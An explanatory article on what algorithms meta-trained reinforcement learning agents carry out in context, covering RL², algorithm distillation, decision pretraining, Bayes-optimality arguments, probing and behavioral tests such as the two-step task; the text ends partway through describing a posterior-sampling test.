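# The algorithms inside meta-trained reinforcement learning agents

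## Background on meta-trained agents and what it means to ask what they compute

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behavior to collect more of them. An ordinary agent learns one task by changing the weights of a neural network over many steps. To make a meta-trained agent, developers train a network on many related tasks, freeze its weights, and give it a new task. Its performance on the new task still improves with experience. Because the weights are fixed, the improvement must come from computation the network performs on the record of what it did and what happened. This computation, which the developers did not specify, might be Bayesian inference about the task, a classical reinforcement learning update rule, planning with a model of the environment, or something no textbook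 describes.

### Tasks and the two loops

The simplest task in this literature is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent has a fixed number of pulls and several arms to choose from, each of which gives a reward with an unknown probability. Pulling the arm that has done best so far favors immediate reward, while pulling another might reveal a better arm. Researchers usually score the agent by its regret, the expected reward it gave up by not pulling the best arm every time.

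A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for acting in a state. In a maze, the states are positions and the actions are steps. A bandit is the special case with a single state. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two jobs an algorithm can do in such a process. Policy evaluation estimates the future reward of a fixed way of acting, which a network can do well without choosing any actions. Control looks for a way of acting that earns more reward.

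Meta-training nests one learning process inside another. The outer process draws a task from a task distribution (a collection of tasks with a probability for each), runs the network on it, adjusts the weights to improve a score, then repeats with another task. The inner process takes place while the network works on a single task. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it as an algorithm that runs in the activations of a recurrent network, a network whose internal state at each step feeds into the next, and that continues to learn after the weights stop changing. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes this as f_θ(D) = RNN_θ(D), meaning that the learning procedure f, applied to the history D, is the recurrent network with weights θ run over that history. Improvement that comes only from the history is called in-context reinforcement learning.

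The learned procedure need not resemble the algorithm that trained it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) stress in *Learning to reinforcement learn* that the learned procedure can have its own effective learning rate and way of exploring. Knowing which algorithm set the weights is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm that the trained network carries out.

### One episode on a two-armed bandit

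Work on such agents goes back to Wang and colleagues and to *RL²* by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016). The title *RL²* refers to using reinforcement learning to find a reinforcement learning algorithm. In the general version of *RL²*, the network receives at each step the current state, its last action, the resulting reward, and a flag marking the end of an episode. The hidden state, the vector of activations that the network passes from one step to the next, is kept between episodes of the same task and cleared when a new task starts.

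Wang and colleagues' smallest experiment is easy to follow through. Each of two arms pays 1 or 0, with win probabilities p₁ and p₂ that a random draw sets anew for every episode, uniformly between 0 and 1. The network is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with 48 hidden units, and an episode lasts 100 pulls. At pull t the network takes in the arm it pulled last, what that pull paid, and the number t. It merges these with the old hidden state and converts the result into a probability for each arm:

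hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, t)

πₜ = softmax(W hₜ)

F and W stand for the frozen weights, and softmax turns arbitrary scores into probabilities. The program draws an arm from πₜ, observes whether it gives a reward, and feeds the outcome to the network at the next pull. A separate output estimates future reward. This estimate is necessary for outer training but isn't used directly to pick the arm.

Suppose the first five pulls produce two wins and a loss on arm 1 and two losses on arm 2. A statistician who knew how the experimenters set up the arms would need only these counts, which are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything in the history relevant to p₁ and p₂. After w wins and l losses, an arm's expected payoff is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), which gives 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.25 for arm 2. The order of the outcomes doesn't matter. But the network isn't instructed to count. Outer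 training shapes what the network stores in its 48 numbers using only the reward.

After 20,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on new bandits. Its regret was lower than that of two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling (which draws one hypothesis from the current belief and acts as if it were true) and UCB (which favors arms that have given high rewards or have seldom been tried). Its regret was higher than that of the Gittins index, the reference for Bayes-optimal play, which achieves the highest average reward over the task distribution. These results average the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they reflect the method's potential more than its typical performance.

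Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern. With 5 arms and 100 pulls, their network earned an average total reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for an approximate Gittins index and 74.7 for Thompson sampling. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, earning 438.9 against 463.7. When they trained the same architecture by supervised learning to imitate the Gittins player, it reached the Gittins level. The network could therefore hold the better algorithm, but outer training by reward had not produced it.

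### Three ways to train such an agent

Duan, Wang and their colleagues trained their agents by reward, with the outer training scoring each agent on the total reward it collected over its whole time in a task. This is why exploration can emerge, because an early pull of a bandit arm that earns nothing can still raise the total if it leads to better pulls later.

Algorithm distillation trains an agent by imitation rather than by maximizing reward. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) first ran a conventional learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved the full history of each run. They then trained a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict each action from the preceding history by minimizing −log P(aₜ | history, current observation). Because the source algorithm improves over each run, the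 transformer has to infer how good the policy in the context is and output a slightly better one. This only works if the context spans enough episodes to show the improvement. As a control, Laskin and colleagues trained the same model only on expert play, which contains no learning, and it did poorly on their bandit test.

A third method is decision pretraining. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the optimal action a* in a query state s, given a set D of past interactions with the task. The trainer can supply a* as a label because the trainer knows the task. The objective has no term for exploration, yet the resulting model explores about as well as hand-designed algorithms. This happens because a model that minimizes −log M(a* | s, D) across many tasks learns to assign each action the probability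 that it is optimal given D. Sampling an action from that distribution is Thompson sampling, known in its general form as posterior sampling. The agent tries many actions when data are scarce because the probabilities are spread out, and they concentrate as data accumulate.

A training objective gives a good first guess about what a network computes, but the guess needs checking. For distillation, the guess is the source algorithm, and for decision pretraining, it is posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence with posterior sampling under stated conditions, and a trained network may only approximate it. Laskin and colleagues report that their distilled agent learned from less data than the algorithm it imitated, so it cannot have been an exact copy. The Gittins gap in *RL²* shows that a network trained by reward can also differ from what its objective suggests.

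The architecture affects where to look for the algorithm. A recurrent network must compress the past into its hidden state, so an algorithm that updates its estimates step by step can run across time steps. A transformer can look back at the stored history whenever it acts, so successive layers may carry out successive rounds of an update. Some decision-pretrained transformers treat the history as an unordered set. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), for example, shuffle the interactions at random during training in *Vintix II*.

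### What counts as finding an algorithm

The claim that a bandit agent "does Bayesian updating" could mean any of three things. The behavioral claim is that the agent makes the same choices as a Bayesian player given the same history. The representational claim is that its activations encode the Bayesian player's variables, such as wins and losses per arm. The causal claim is that those variables produce the agent's actions, so that altering one of them changes its choice the same way it would in the Bayesian algorithm.

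Behavior can clearly distinguish some candidates. One alternative to counting keeps a running value V for each arm, starting at 0.5, and moves it halfway towards each new reward, V ← V + ½(r − V). V is 0.44 after win, win, loss and 0.81 after loss, win, win. The counting player's estimate is 0.6 in both cases, so an experimenter can look for histories on which the two would choose differently. An agent's score can also rule out a candidate. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a meta-trained transformer outperformed agents that ran Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value for each action in each state, on the same data, so the transformer is not running those versions of Q-learning.

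Other candidate algorithms can't be told apart by the choices they make. If the step size in the running-value rule is 1/n instead of ½, where n is the number of pulls of that arm so far, V becomes the arm's plain average. An agent that stores V and n then has exactly the same information as one that stores wins and losses. The two can act identically forever and differ only in how they represent that information internally, which may or may not matter.

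A cruder behavioral test is to remove the reward and check whether the agent still learns. Wang and colleagues' agent fell to chance without its reward input. *Vintix* (2025) reports the same comparison for a transformer trained by algorithm distillation on simulated robot tasks. On one group of tasks, the version trained without rewards still improved, but more slowly, and ended up performing worse. Reward evidently matters to both agents, but these results do not show which algorithm processes it.

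Moeini and colleagues call it a hypothesis that the forward pass of such networks implements a reinforcement learning algorithm. They mention another possibility for the early agents, which did well only on tasks close to their training tasks: the network may identify which training task the new one most resembles and act accordingly. These two explanations can coincide. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the arms are linked, and only two bandits exist, with win probabilities (0.75, 0.25) or (0.25, 0.75). Each win on arm 1 or loss on arm 2 multiplies the odds of the first bandit by 3, and each of the opposite outcomes divides them by 3. The entire belief is therefore one number, and optimal learning is the same as task identification. The two explanations differ when tasks vary continuously or are unlike any in training, so tests on such tasks are more informative.

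### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually test a representational claim by training a probe. They run the frozen network through many episodes and record the hidden state h and the quantity of interest y at each step, where y might be the number of wins on arm 1. They then fit a small model to predict y from h. A linear probe has the form y ≈ w·h + b. If it predicts well on held-out episodes, the hidden state contains y in an easily readable form.

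A successful probe shows that the network's activations contain certain information, but the network may not use it. Three features of the bandit agent show how a probe could succeed without revealing what the network computes.

- The pull number t is an input. Traces of it will probably linger in the hidden state whether or not later computation depends on them.
- Outer training attaches a value estimate to the same hidden state that produces the actions. A probe for expected future reward should succeed, because training put that quantity there for the benefit of the estimate.
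- An agent that has won often on arm 1 will tend to prefer arm 1. A probe fitted to wins may really be picking up the preference, which is closer to the output than to any count.

A comparison with an untrained network of the same shape helps with the first of these, since a random network also retains traces of its inputs. A probe's failure can also be misleading. For example, a linear probe for wins might do badly on a network that stores both the average and the number of pulls, because wins are the product of the two and a product is not a linear function.

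Testing causal claims requires other tools. Attribution methods estimate how much each input or internal component contributed to an output, often from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change under a tiny change to that component. These methods take little compute and can cover a whole network at once, but a gradient is a local approximation and can miss a component whose effect has leveled off. Ablation removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average, then measures how much worse the network performs. A drop in performance shows that something downstream relied on the component, though zeroing can also push the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, where it might fail for unrelated reasons. If performance doesn't drop, the network may still normally use the component, because another component may be able to do the same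 job once it is removed.

Activation editing is the most specific of these tests because it sets a variable to a chosen value, whereas ablation destroys the variable. With the linear probe above, replacing h by h + (δ/‖w‖²)w raises the probe's reading by exactly δ. An experimenter can add three wins to the count for arm 2 this way, or copy activations from an episode in which the wins happened, and check whether the agent then pulls arm 2 as often as the proposed algorithm would after three real wins. If behavior changes by the predicted amount as well as in the predicted direction, that is strong evidence for the algorithm, particularly if unrelated behavior stays the same. However, the probe's direction may overlap with the direction that encodes preference, in which case the edit pushes the agent towards arm 2 without affecting any count. Good experiments therefore edit several variables,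 with a different predicted pattern of behavior for each.

### The largest agents

The best-known meta-trained agent is AdA (Adaptive Agent), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023). DeepMind trained it with reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world where objects can turn into other objects when they meet, under rules that the task may hide from the agent. The agent gets several tries at each task and keeps its memory between them. The single-player version has 353 million parameters, and the version also trained on cooperative two-player tasks has 533 million. Extra tries raised AdA's scores on more than 80 percent of held-out test tasks, and on 30 hand-made tasks it improved about as fast as human players.

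The team describes AdA's early tries as hypothesis-driven exploration because its trajectories show it trying combinations of objects until one works, then repeating the solution more efficiently. An experiment gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. Training with more tries per task and a longer memory improved performance on late tries, and the team concludes that AdA draws on experience from many tries, not just the last one. That constrains what the memory must contain, but a network could behave this way without representing anything that should be called a hypothesis. Probing for foresight would need particular care, because outer training fits a component that predicts reward, value and actions up to four steps ahead from the transformer's output. This training alone should make some information about the future readable in that output.

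Later agents are larger than AdA. The model in *Vintix II* has 928 million parameters and learned by decision pretraining on 209 tasks in 10 domains, from robot hands to heating and ventilation control. Its predecessor, *Vintix*, had 332 million. Kulak (2026), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, trained a 308-million-parameter transformer, with variants up to 736 million, on about 3,000 environments. The tests mostly reuse training environments, so Kulak leaves open whether the model learned transferable strategies or behavior specific to each environment, and it is not yet clear that the model belongs in this family.

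Published mechanistic analyses of these networks are hard to find, if any exist, and the published evidence for their abilities consists of scores and observed behavior. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the research that led to AdA, still class AdA as a black-box model and list a better understanding of such models as future work. Recent mechanistic studies have examined far simpler systems. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show which weights let a simplified transformer block implement two standard learning rules, and find the same structure after training the block on randomly generated decision processes small enough to write out as tables.

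## Mathematical arguments for what meta-training should produce

Researchers had a reason to expect Bayesian behavior from meta-trained agents before examining their internals. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that scoring an agent on its average return over sampled tasks poses a Bayesian problem, whether or not the developers intended this. An agent that fully solves this problem must act as an ideal Bayesian would, and it needs a memory that can support those actions.

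### Why average return is a Bayesian objective

Write θ for whatever is hidden in a task, such as the win probabilities of a bandit's arms, and P(θ) for the task distribution. The developers want the agent π with the highest value of

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) · E[return of π in task θ].

A Bayesian decision maker whose prior (the belief held before any evidence) is P(θ) maximizes exactly this quantity. The sum is usually too large to compute, so outer training draws N tasks, runs the agent in each, and averages the returns:

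J(π) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ (return of π in task θₙ).

Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random draws that approximates an exact sum. The agent never sees θ, so it must respond to a given history in the same way whichever task produced it. The best response is the one with the highest average return over all the tasks that could have produced that history, where each task is weighted by its probability given the history, according to Bayes' rule.

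A single arm, with a win probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode, shows how the training data comes to reflect Bayes' rule. Over many episodes, the arm wins its first pull half the time. Among the episodes that begin with a win, it wins the second pull two-thirds of the time, because good arms produce more first wins than bad ones. A network trained on these episodes to predict the second outcome will learn to answer 2/3 after a win, which is also the Bayesian answer. It learns this by matching frequencies, without anyone calculating a posterior (the updated belief). Ortega and colleagues describe the samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule, which reduces inference to curve fitting.

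The argument is simplest for prediction, where the data don't depend on the network's outputs. Acting is harder because the agent's choices determine which histories it sees, and no optimal policy is available to copy. In Ortega and colleagues' procedure for producing a Bayes-optimal agent, training therefore fits estimates of future reward to the agent's experience while slowly shifting the agent from random actions to the ones with the highest estimates.

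### What the memory has to carry

The belief state is the probability distribution over θ given everything observed so far. In the standard Bayesian bandit, as described in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019), each outcome changes only the belief about the arm that produced it. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) uses this to recast the bandit as a Markov decision process whose state is the current belief. Each pull then earns a reward and moves the agent to a new belief. An optimal policy for this process explores whenever the new belief is likely to be worth more than the immediate reward it gives up, so it needs no separate exploration bonus.

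A recurrent agent remembers the past only through its hidden state. If two histories require different behavior later, they must produce different hidden states. In this sense, the hidden state must contain a sufficient statistic of the history.

Ortega and colleagues describe the result of meta-training as a state machine, a graph with a node for each memory state and an arrow for each possible observation. For a coin of unknown bias, heads then tails leads to the same node as tails then heads, so the graph is a lattice of counts. Merging histories this way makes the learning problem manageable. A two-armed bandit with 20 pulls has about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible final counts of wins and losses for each arm. When a family of tasks lacks this kind of symmetry, the number of cases the network must learn grows exponentially with episode length.

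Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells to predict coin tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The plot looked much like the lattice. This was a visual comparison on one small problem, and *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) later tested the claim quantitatively. The theory doesn't imply that the memory states must form a lattice. The training objective doesn't reward a compact memory, so a network could store the sequences heads-tails and tails-heads as separate states and still predict optimally, and two training runs could produce different graphs.

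### Two pulls worked out by hand

Suppose an agent has two pulls left and knows that arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55. Arm B gives the same reward with an unknown probability, over which the agent has a uniform prior.

Pulling A twice earns 1.10 on average. Pulling B first earns only 0.5 on that pull, but the outcome is informative. After a win, B's expected payoff is 2/3 and the agent should stay with it. After a loss, B's expected payoff is 1/3 and the agent should switch to A. The average total is

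0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108.

The Bayes-optimal agent therefore tries B, even though A has the higher expected payoff on the next pull. A greedy agent, which always pulls the arm with the highest expected payoff, pulls A twice and learns nothing about B.

A posterior sampler draws a value for B's win probability from its belief and pulls B if the value exceeds 0.55. Under a uniform belief, this happens 45% of the time. The rule does not depend on how many pulls are left, so the agent sometimes tries B on the last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns. Its average total is about 1.074, lower than the greedy agent's. Over a long task, posterior sampling eventually finds out whether B is better and approaches an average of 0.65 per pull, while the greedy agent stays at 0.55.

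The Gittins index turns the same look-ahead into a score for each arm. B's index is the payoff λ of a known arm that would leave the agent indifferent between the two. With two pulls left,

2λ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5λ,

so λ is 0.556, just above A's 0.55. With one pull left B's index is 0.5, and with three it is 0.591, because information is worth more when there is more time to use it.

Solving a Bayesian bandit exactly normally requires a calculation over the beliefs about all arms together, which quickly becomes intractable. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) credits Gittins with showing in 1979 that, when future rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon, an agent can play optimally by computing one index per arm and pulling the arm with the highest. This result doesn't hold in general for a fixed number of pulls. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index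 Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a two-armed case where the index strategy and the Bayes-optimal policy choose differently, though the two behaved almost identically in simulations with two arms and short horizons. The Gittins player in the 100-pull experiments of Duan and colleagues is thus a close approximation to the optimal policy, and their network's slightly higher score on the five-armed bandit doesn't mean that it beat Bayes-optimal play.

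### How much the argument assumes

Ortega and colleagues' argument applies to a network that can represent the optimal agent, has been fully optimized, and faces tasks from the training distribution.

Capacity is the hardest of these to check directly. As Mikulik and colleagues point out, a network must at least be able to represent the distinct states of the optimal solution, but no one knows how to measure a network's effective capacity precisely. For transformers, there are proofs that suitable weights exist. In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) construct weights that closely approximate Thompson sampling on bandits with linear rewards, using a number of layers that grows roughly with the square root of the number of pulls. For small decision processes with H steps per episode, they use 2H + 8 layers to run a softened version of UCB-VI, a near-optimal algorithm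 that explores by assigning optimistic values to untried actions. These constructions show that a transformer can implement the algorithms, but not that training would find the weights.

Ortega and colleagues themselves call complete optimization a "very strong assumption", and the two-pull example shows why. Trying B first earns only 0.008 more reward on average than pulling A twice. The totals vary so much by chance that a simple simulation comparing the two plans would need about 60,000 episodes of each for the difference to reach two standard errors. Training methods can reduce this noise, but the difference remains small.

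Early in training, reward can also discourage exploration because the agent can't yet use what it finds. If a network hasn't learned to respond to B's outcome and always pulls A second, trying B first gives an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, less than the 1.10 from pulling A twice. Training therefore pushes the network away from B, and the less it pulls B, the fewer chances it has to learn how to use a win on B. This is one reason to keep the agent's actions random for a while, as Ortega and colleagues do. A failure of optimization is also the most likely explanation for the shortfall Duan and colleagues saw with 50 arms.

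An agent can earn a nearly optimal return without acting Bayes-optimally, so an experimenter who saw only the returns could easily mistake a greedy agent for a Bayes-optimal one. In the example, the greedy agent's return is less than 1% below the best possible, yet its first choice is always the opposite of the Bayes-optimal one.

The task distribution matters because "Bayes-optimal" always means optimal for some prior. If B's win probability came from the range 0.4 to 0.6 instead, its average would still be 0.5, but a win would raise its expected payoff only to about 0.507, so trying B would never be worthwhile. An agent trained perfectly on those tasks would correctly learn to ignore B, and would ignore it even in a test where B wins 90% of the time. The theory also does not cover episodes longer than those in training, where the memory may enter states it has never been in.

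An experiment by Laskin and colleagues fits this account. In their 10-armed bandit, rewards fell mostly on odd-numbered arms in 95% of training cases and on even-numbered arms in 95% of test cases. An *RL²* agent trained by reward and a transformer trained on the histories of UCB both learned well when the tests resembled training, but the transformer did better when the pattern was reversed. Training an agent to maximize average return encourages a preference for odd arms. UCB has no such preference built in, so a good imitation of it shouldn't have a strong one either.

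### What changes with labels or learning histories

Lin and colleagues put both kinds of supervised training into one framework. One algorithm collects the histories, and an expert, which may have information the histories lack, supplies an action for each step. The trained transformer approaches the expert's average response given the information available to the transformer, so its behavior depends on the choice of expert and on the expert's information.

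If the expert knows the task and always names the best arm, the label in the two-pull example is B whenever B's win probability exceeds 0.55, which is true of 45% of tasks. A network that minimizes log loss will therefore output 0.45 for B when the history is empty, the same probability as the posterior sampler. This output doesn't change with the number of pulls remaining, because the label depends only on which arm is better, not on whether information is still useful. Reward training and label training on the same tasks thus have different optimal agents, and even perfect training on the labels would not produce Bayes-optimal play here.

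Lee and colleagues prove that label training leads to posterior sampling in decision processes generally, including bandits. They assume that the network matches the training distribution exactly, that this distribution covers every case the network will meet, and that the data are "compliant". Data are compliant if the collector chose actions using only what the histories show, with no private knowledge of the task. If the collector knew the best arm and favored it, the network would learn to treat frequent pulls of an arm as evidence that the arm is good. When it later chose its own arms, it could wrongly treat its early pulls as if an informed collector had made them. Ortega and colleagues guard against the same error by having the agent choose the actions during training while the expert only supplies the labels.

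Lee and colleagues show that, with compliant data and ideal training, random pulls and a careful learning algorithm's pulls should produce the same behavior if both cover the same cases. The trained agent can also outperform the algorithm that collected its data. In their linear bandit, where arms share hidden features, they collected histories with a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the features. That algorithm's regret guarantee worsens with the number of arms, whereas the guarantee for the ideal trained transformer depends on the number of features, which may be far smaller.

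Tasks with several steps need a further change. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor. A posterior sampler picks an end and walks to it. A network trained on single labels gives left and right a 50% probability each at every position, so it may wander back and forth in the middle. The theorem therefore covers a modified network that also receives the current episode's earlier states and actions, so that after a first step to the left it can keep going left. Lee and colleagues didn't use this modification in their experiments, and they describe the simpler method as an approximation for such tasks. The two methods are the same in a bandit.

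Lin and colleagues replace the exact match with an error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained transformer's average total reward over T steps differs from the target algorithm's by at most

c · T² · √R · (√(log(𝒩T/δ)/n) + √ε),

where c is a constant, n is the number of training histories, 𝒩 measures the size of the set of possible networks, and ε measures how closely the best of them fits the target. R compares the target algorithm with the one that collected the data. If the data come from random pulls of two arms, R nearly doubles with every pull once Thompson sampling has settled on a favorite. Over 20 pulls it could approach a million. Training may work well anyway, since this is an upper limit on the error, but for long tasks the guarantee is very loose. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, report that practically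 trained models fail statistical tests of the posterior-sampling claim.

For algorithm distillation, the expert is the same algorithm that produced the histories, so R equals 1 and the target is the source algorithm. A distilled greedy agent would pull A twice. Lin and colleagues conclude that a weak source leads to a weak learner no matter how many histories it trains on. Laskin and colleagues found that their transformer learned from less data than its source, but their setup differed from the theorem's. They trained on excerpts shorter than the full history, and most of their sources were neural networks whose changing weights the transformer never saw. The transformer's target was the average action of all the sources that might have produced the excerpt it saw, and this average only loosely matches any one of them.

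### Why the best behavior leaves the computation open

These results all concern the actions an agent takes, but researchers often restate them as descriptions of a process. According to *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), for example, a decision-pretrained transformer is equivalent to a procedure that implicitly forms a posterior over tasks, samples a task from it, and follows that task's optimal policy. Lee and colleagues' theorem shows that the transformer's actions have the same probabilities as that procedure's actions. In the two-pull example, the network outputs 0.45 and a random number generator outside the network picks the arm. The network does not need to sample a task, and the 0.45 could be a stored constant. Chen and colleagues accordingly define a posterior sampler by its action probabilities alone, without requiring it to maintain a posterior.

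The same gap exists for reward training. The calculation above found the Bayes-optimal policy by working through both outcomes of pulling B and comparing totals. The policy is a short rule: pull B, then stay with B after a win and switch to A after a loss. A network could store this rule without representing the 2/3, the 1.108 or any future outcome. Outer training would have made the comparison over thousands of episodes and left only the resulting rule in the weights. Ortega and colleagues call this amortization and say such agents behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model.

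The requirement on memory is also weaker here than for prediction. A network that predicts B's next outcome must remember enough to output 2/3 or 1/3, while the two-pull agent needs to remember only whether B just won. Longer tasks require more memory but not necessarily planning, because a network could count wins and losses for each arm and apply a learned formula that approximates the Gittins index, with the look-ahead built into the formula.

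Knowing that training has reached the best possible score may not be enough to identify the algorithm. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) study a transformer trained for policy evaluation. They prove that one of the global minimizers of its training loss can implement temporal-difference learning, which corrects each value estimate using the next one. If other weights reach the same minimum by another method, the loss alone cannot determine which method training will produce. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) observes that there is much less theory about agents trained by reward than about supervised ones.

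Some of a network's behavior doesn't affect its score. A perfectly trained two-pull agent always starts with B, so its average return doesn't depend on what it would do after starting with A. If an experimenter forces it to start with A, an agent that looks ahead will work out that A is the better choice for the last pull as well, while an agent that stored the rule might do anything.

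## Behavioral tests of which algorithm an agent follows

A behavioral test compares an agent's choices with those of known algorithms. It requires no access to activations, so researchers can give the same test to networks, people and animals. Wang and colleagues borrowed one such test, the two-step task, from neuroscience. Neuroscientists use it to distinguish model-free learners, which act on stored action values, from model-based learners, which predict where each action leads and evaluate the resulting state.

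### The two-step task

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard version of the two-step task. On each trial the subject first chooses action A or B. A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but a random 30% of trials have a rare transition, in which the destinations swap. In the second state the subject chooses again and may receive a reward. The reward probabilities drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

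The rare transitions reveal most about the subject's strategy. Suppose the subject chooses A, makes a rare transition to *b* and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits A and repeats it. A model-based learner raises its estimate of *b*'s value and switches to B, which usually leads there. Researchers therefore measure the stay probability, how often the subject repeats its first choice on the next trial. A reward after a common transition raises this probability for both learners, but a reward after a rare transition raises it for the model-free learner and lowers it for the model-based learner.

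Planning brings almost no extra reward in the standard two-step task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-based learner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and a model-free one on 55.8%, against 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also finds no gain in accuracy from planning. Wang and colleagues therefore used a modified version with common transitions on 75% of trials. One second-stage state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, assigned at random for each ten-trial episode. The better first action is rewarded on 70% of trials (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and the worse one on 30%.

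Wang and colleagues trained the network's weights with a model-free algorithm, yet its stay probabilities had the pattern that neuroscientists conventionally read as model-based. DeepMind later used agents like this one to model the prefrontal cortex, and proposed that this brain region learns quickly because dopamine, a chemical signal linked to reward, carries model-based information about the task. But the stay pattern is weak evidence that an agent plans, and Wang and colleagues cite Akam and colleagues for other interpretations.

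### How a habit can look like a plan

The stay-probability analysis can make a model-free learner look model-based. Akam and colleagues simulated a simplified task with common transitions on 80% of trials and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the two second states. Their model-free learner didn't use transitions, yet its stay probabilities depended on the combination of reward and transition. This happens because the learner is more likely to choose correctly when its values for A and B are far apart, and correct choices lead more often to rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. Those trials therefore tend to begin with a strong preference for the chosen action, which carries over to the next trial. Adding a term for correct choices to the regression removed the false signal. This artifact probably doesn't explain the network's result, since such a learner should still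 repeat rewarded choices more often overall.

A more serious problem is that a model-free agent with a richer memory can produce the model-based stay pattern even after the correction. Akam and colleagues' "reward-as-cue" agent remembers which second state it reached on the last trial and whether it won there. It learns separate values for A and B in each of the four combinations, and ends up with a fixed habit of choosing A after a win in *a* or a loss in *b*, and B otherwise. A regression on earlier trials distinguishes this agent from a model-based learner, because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas past rewards gradually lose their influence on a model-based learner.

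Their "latent-state" agent is harder to distinguish from a model-based learner. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate which second state currently pays better, then applies a fixed rule of choosing A for *a* and B for *b*. It never evaluates the consequences of an action. Its performance did not differ significantly from the model-based learner's, and the regression on earlier trials looked much the same for both. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting each model to simulated choices, because the agents update their estimates differently. The model-based learner adjusts a separate value for each state, while the latent-state agent uses the fact that when one state is good the other is bad.

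In Wang and colleagues' version, even this difference disappears if the planner uses the same belief. Let q be the probability that *a* is the good state. The expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8q in *a* and 0.9 − 0.8q in *b*. A planner weights these by the transition probabilities and finds that

value of A − value of B = 0.5 × [(0.1 + 0.8q) − (0.9 − 0.8q)] = 0.8q − 0.4.

It chooses A when q is above one half, as does the latent-state rule, so the two agree after every possible history. As in the bandit with linked arms, the whole belief is one number, but each outcome now changes the odds by a factor of 9. Outer training kept the transition probabilities constant, so the network could have stored the link from the good state to the right action without any model of what its actions do.

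The simplest habits fail when the transitions change, so *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) uses a task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. A habit of always choosing A after a win in *a* then stops working. A network meta-trained on such reversals would have to track more, but it could still do the task without planning. With two possible good states and two transition patterns, there are only four cases, so the network could estimate the probability of each and store the right first action for it.

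### Two conditions that every posterior sampler meets

A test can also start from a property that all members of a class of algorithms share. Chen and colleagues used this approach to check whether decision-pretrained transformers (DPT) are posterior samplers in practice, as theory predicts under ideal training. They define a posterior sampler only by its action probabilities and allow any prior, so a network with a mistaken prior would still qualify.

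Any such sampler must treat two histories alike if they share the same sufficient statistic. In a standard bandit, this means the same number of pulls and the same total reward for each arm. Chen and colleagues changed histories in two ways that preserve these numbers. They either sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with their average plus random noise, adjusted to keep the total the same.

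The other condition is the martingale property, which requires the sampler's current probability of choosing an arm to equal the average of its future probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is under its current beliefs. In the two-pull example, where arm A wins with probability 0.55 and arm B has a uniform prior, a posterior sampler first picks B with probability 0.45. This rises to 0.6975 after one win on B and falls to 0.2025 after one loss. The uniform prior makes a win and a loss equally likely, and 0.5 × 0.6975 + 0.5 × 0.2025 = 0.45. If the average were higher, the agent could predict that new evidence would, on average, raise its belief that B is better, and a Bayesian agent would already have raised it.

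Testing this property requires a model that can generate its own future data, and DPT predicts only actions. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT' learns to name the optimal action and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in histories that Thompson sampling produced. All the models were small transformers with four layers. The tasks were

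- five-armed bandits with Gaussian rewards, over up to 500 pulls;
- five-armed bandits with win-or-lose rewards, also over up to 500 pulls;
- ten-armed linear bandits, where two hidden numbers determine the average rewards of all arms, over up to 200 pulls.

For the sufficient-statistic test, write D for a history, σ(D) for its altered version and π(a | D) for the probability of arm a. The difference is

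X = π(a | D) − π(a | σ(D)).

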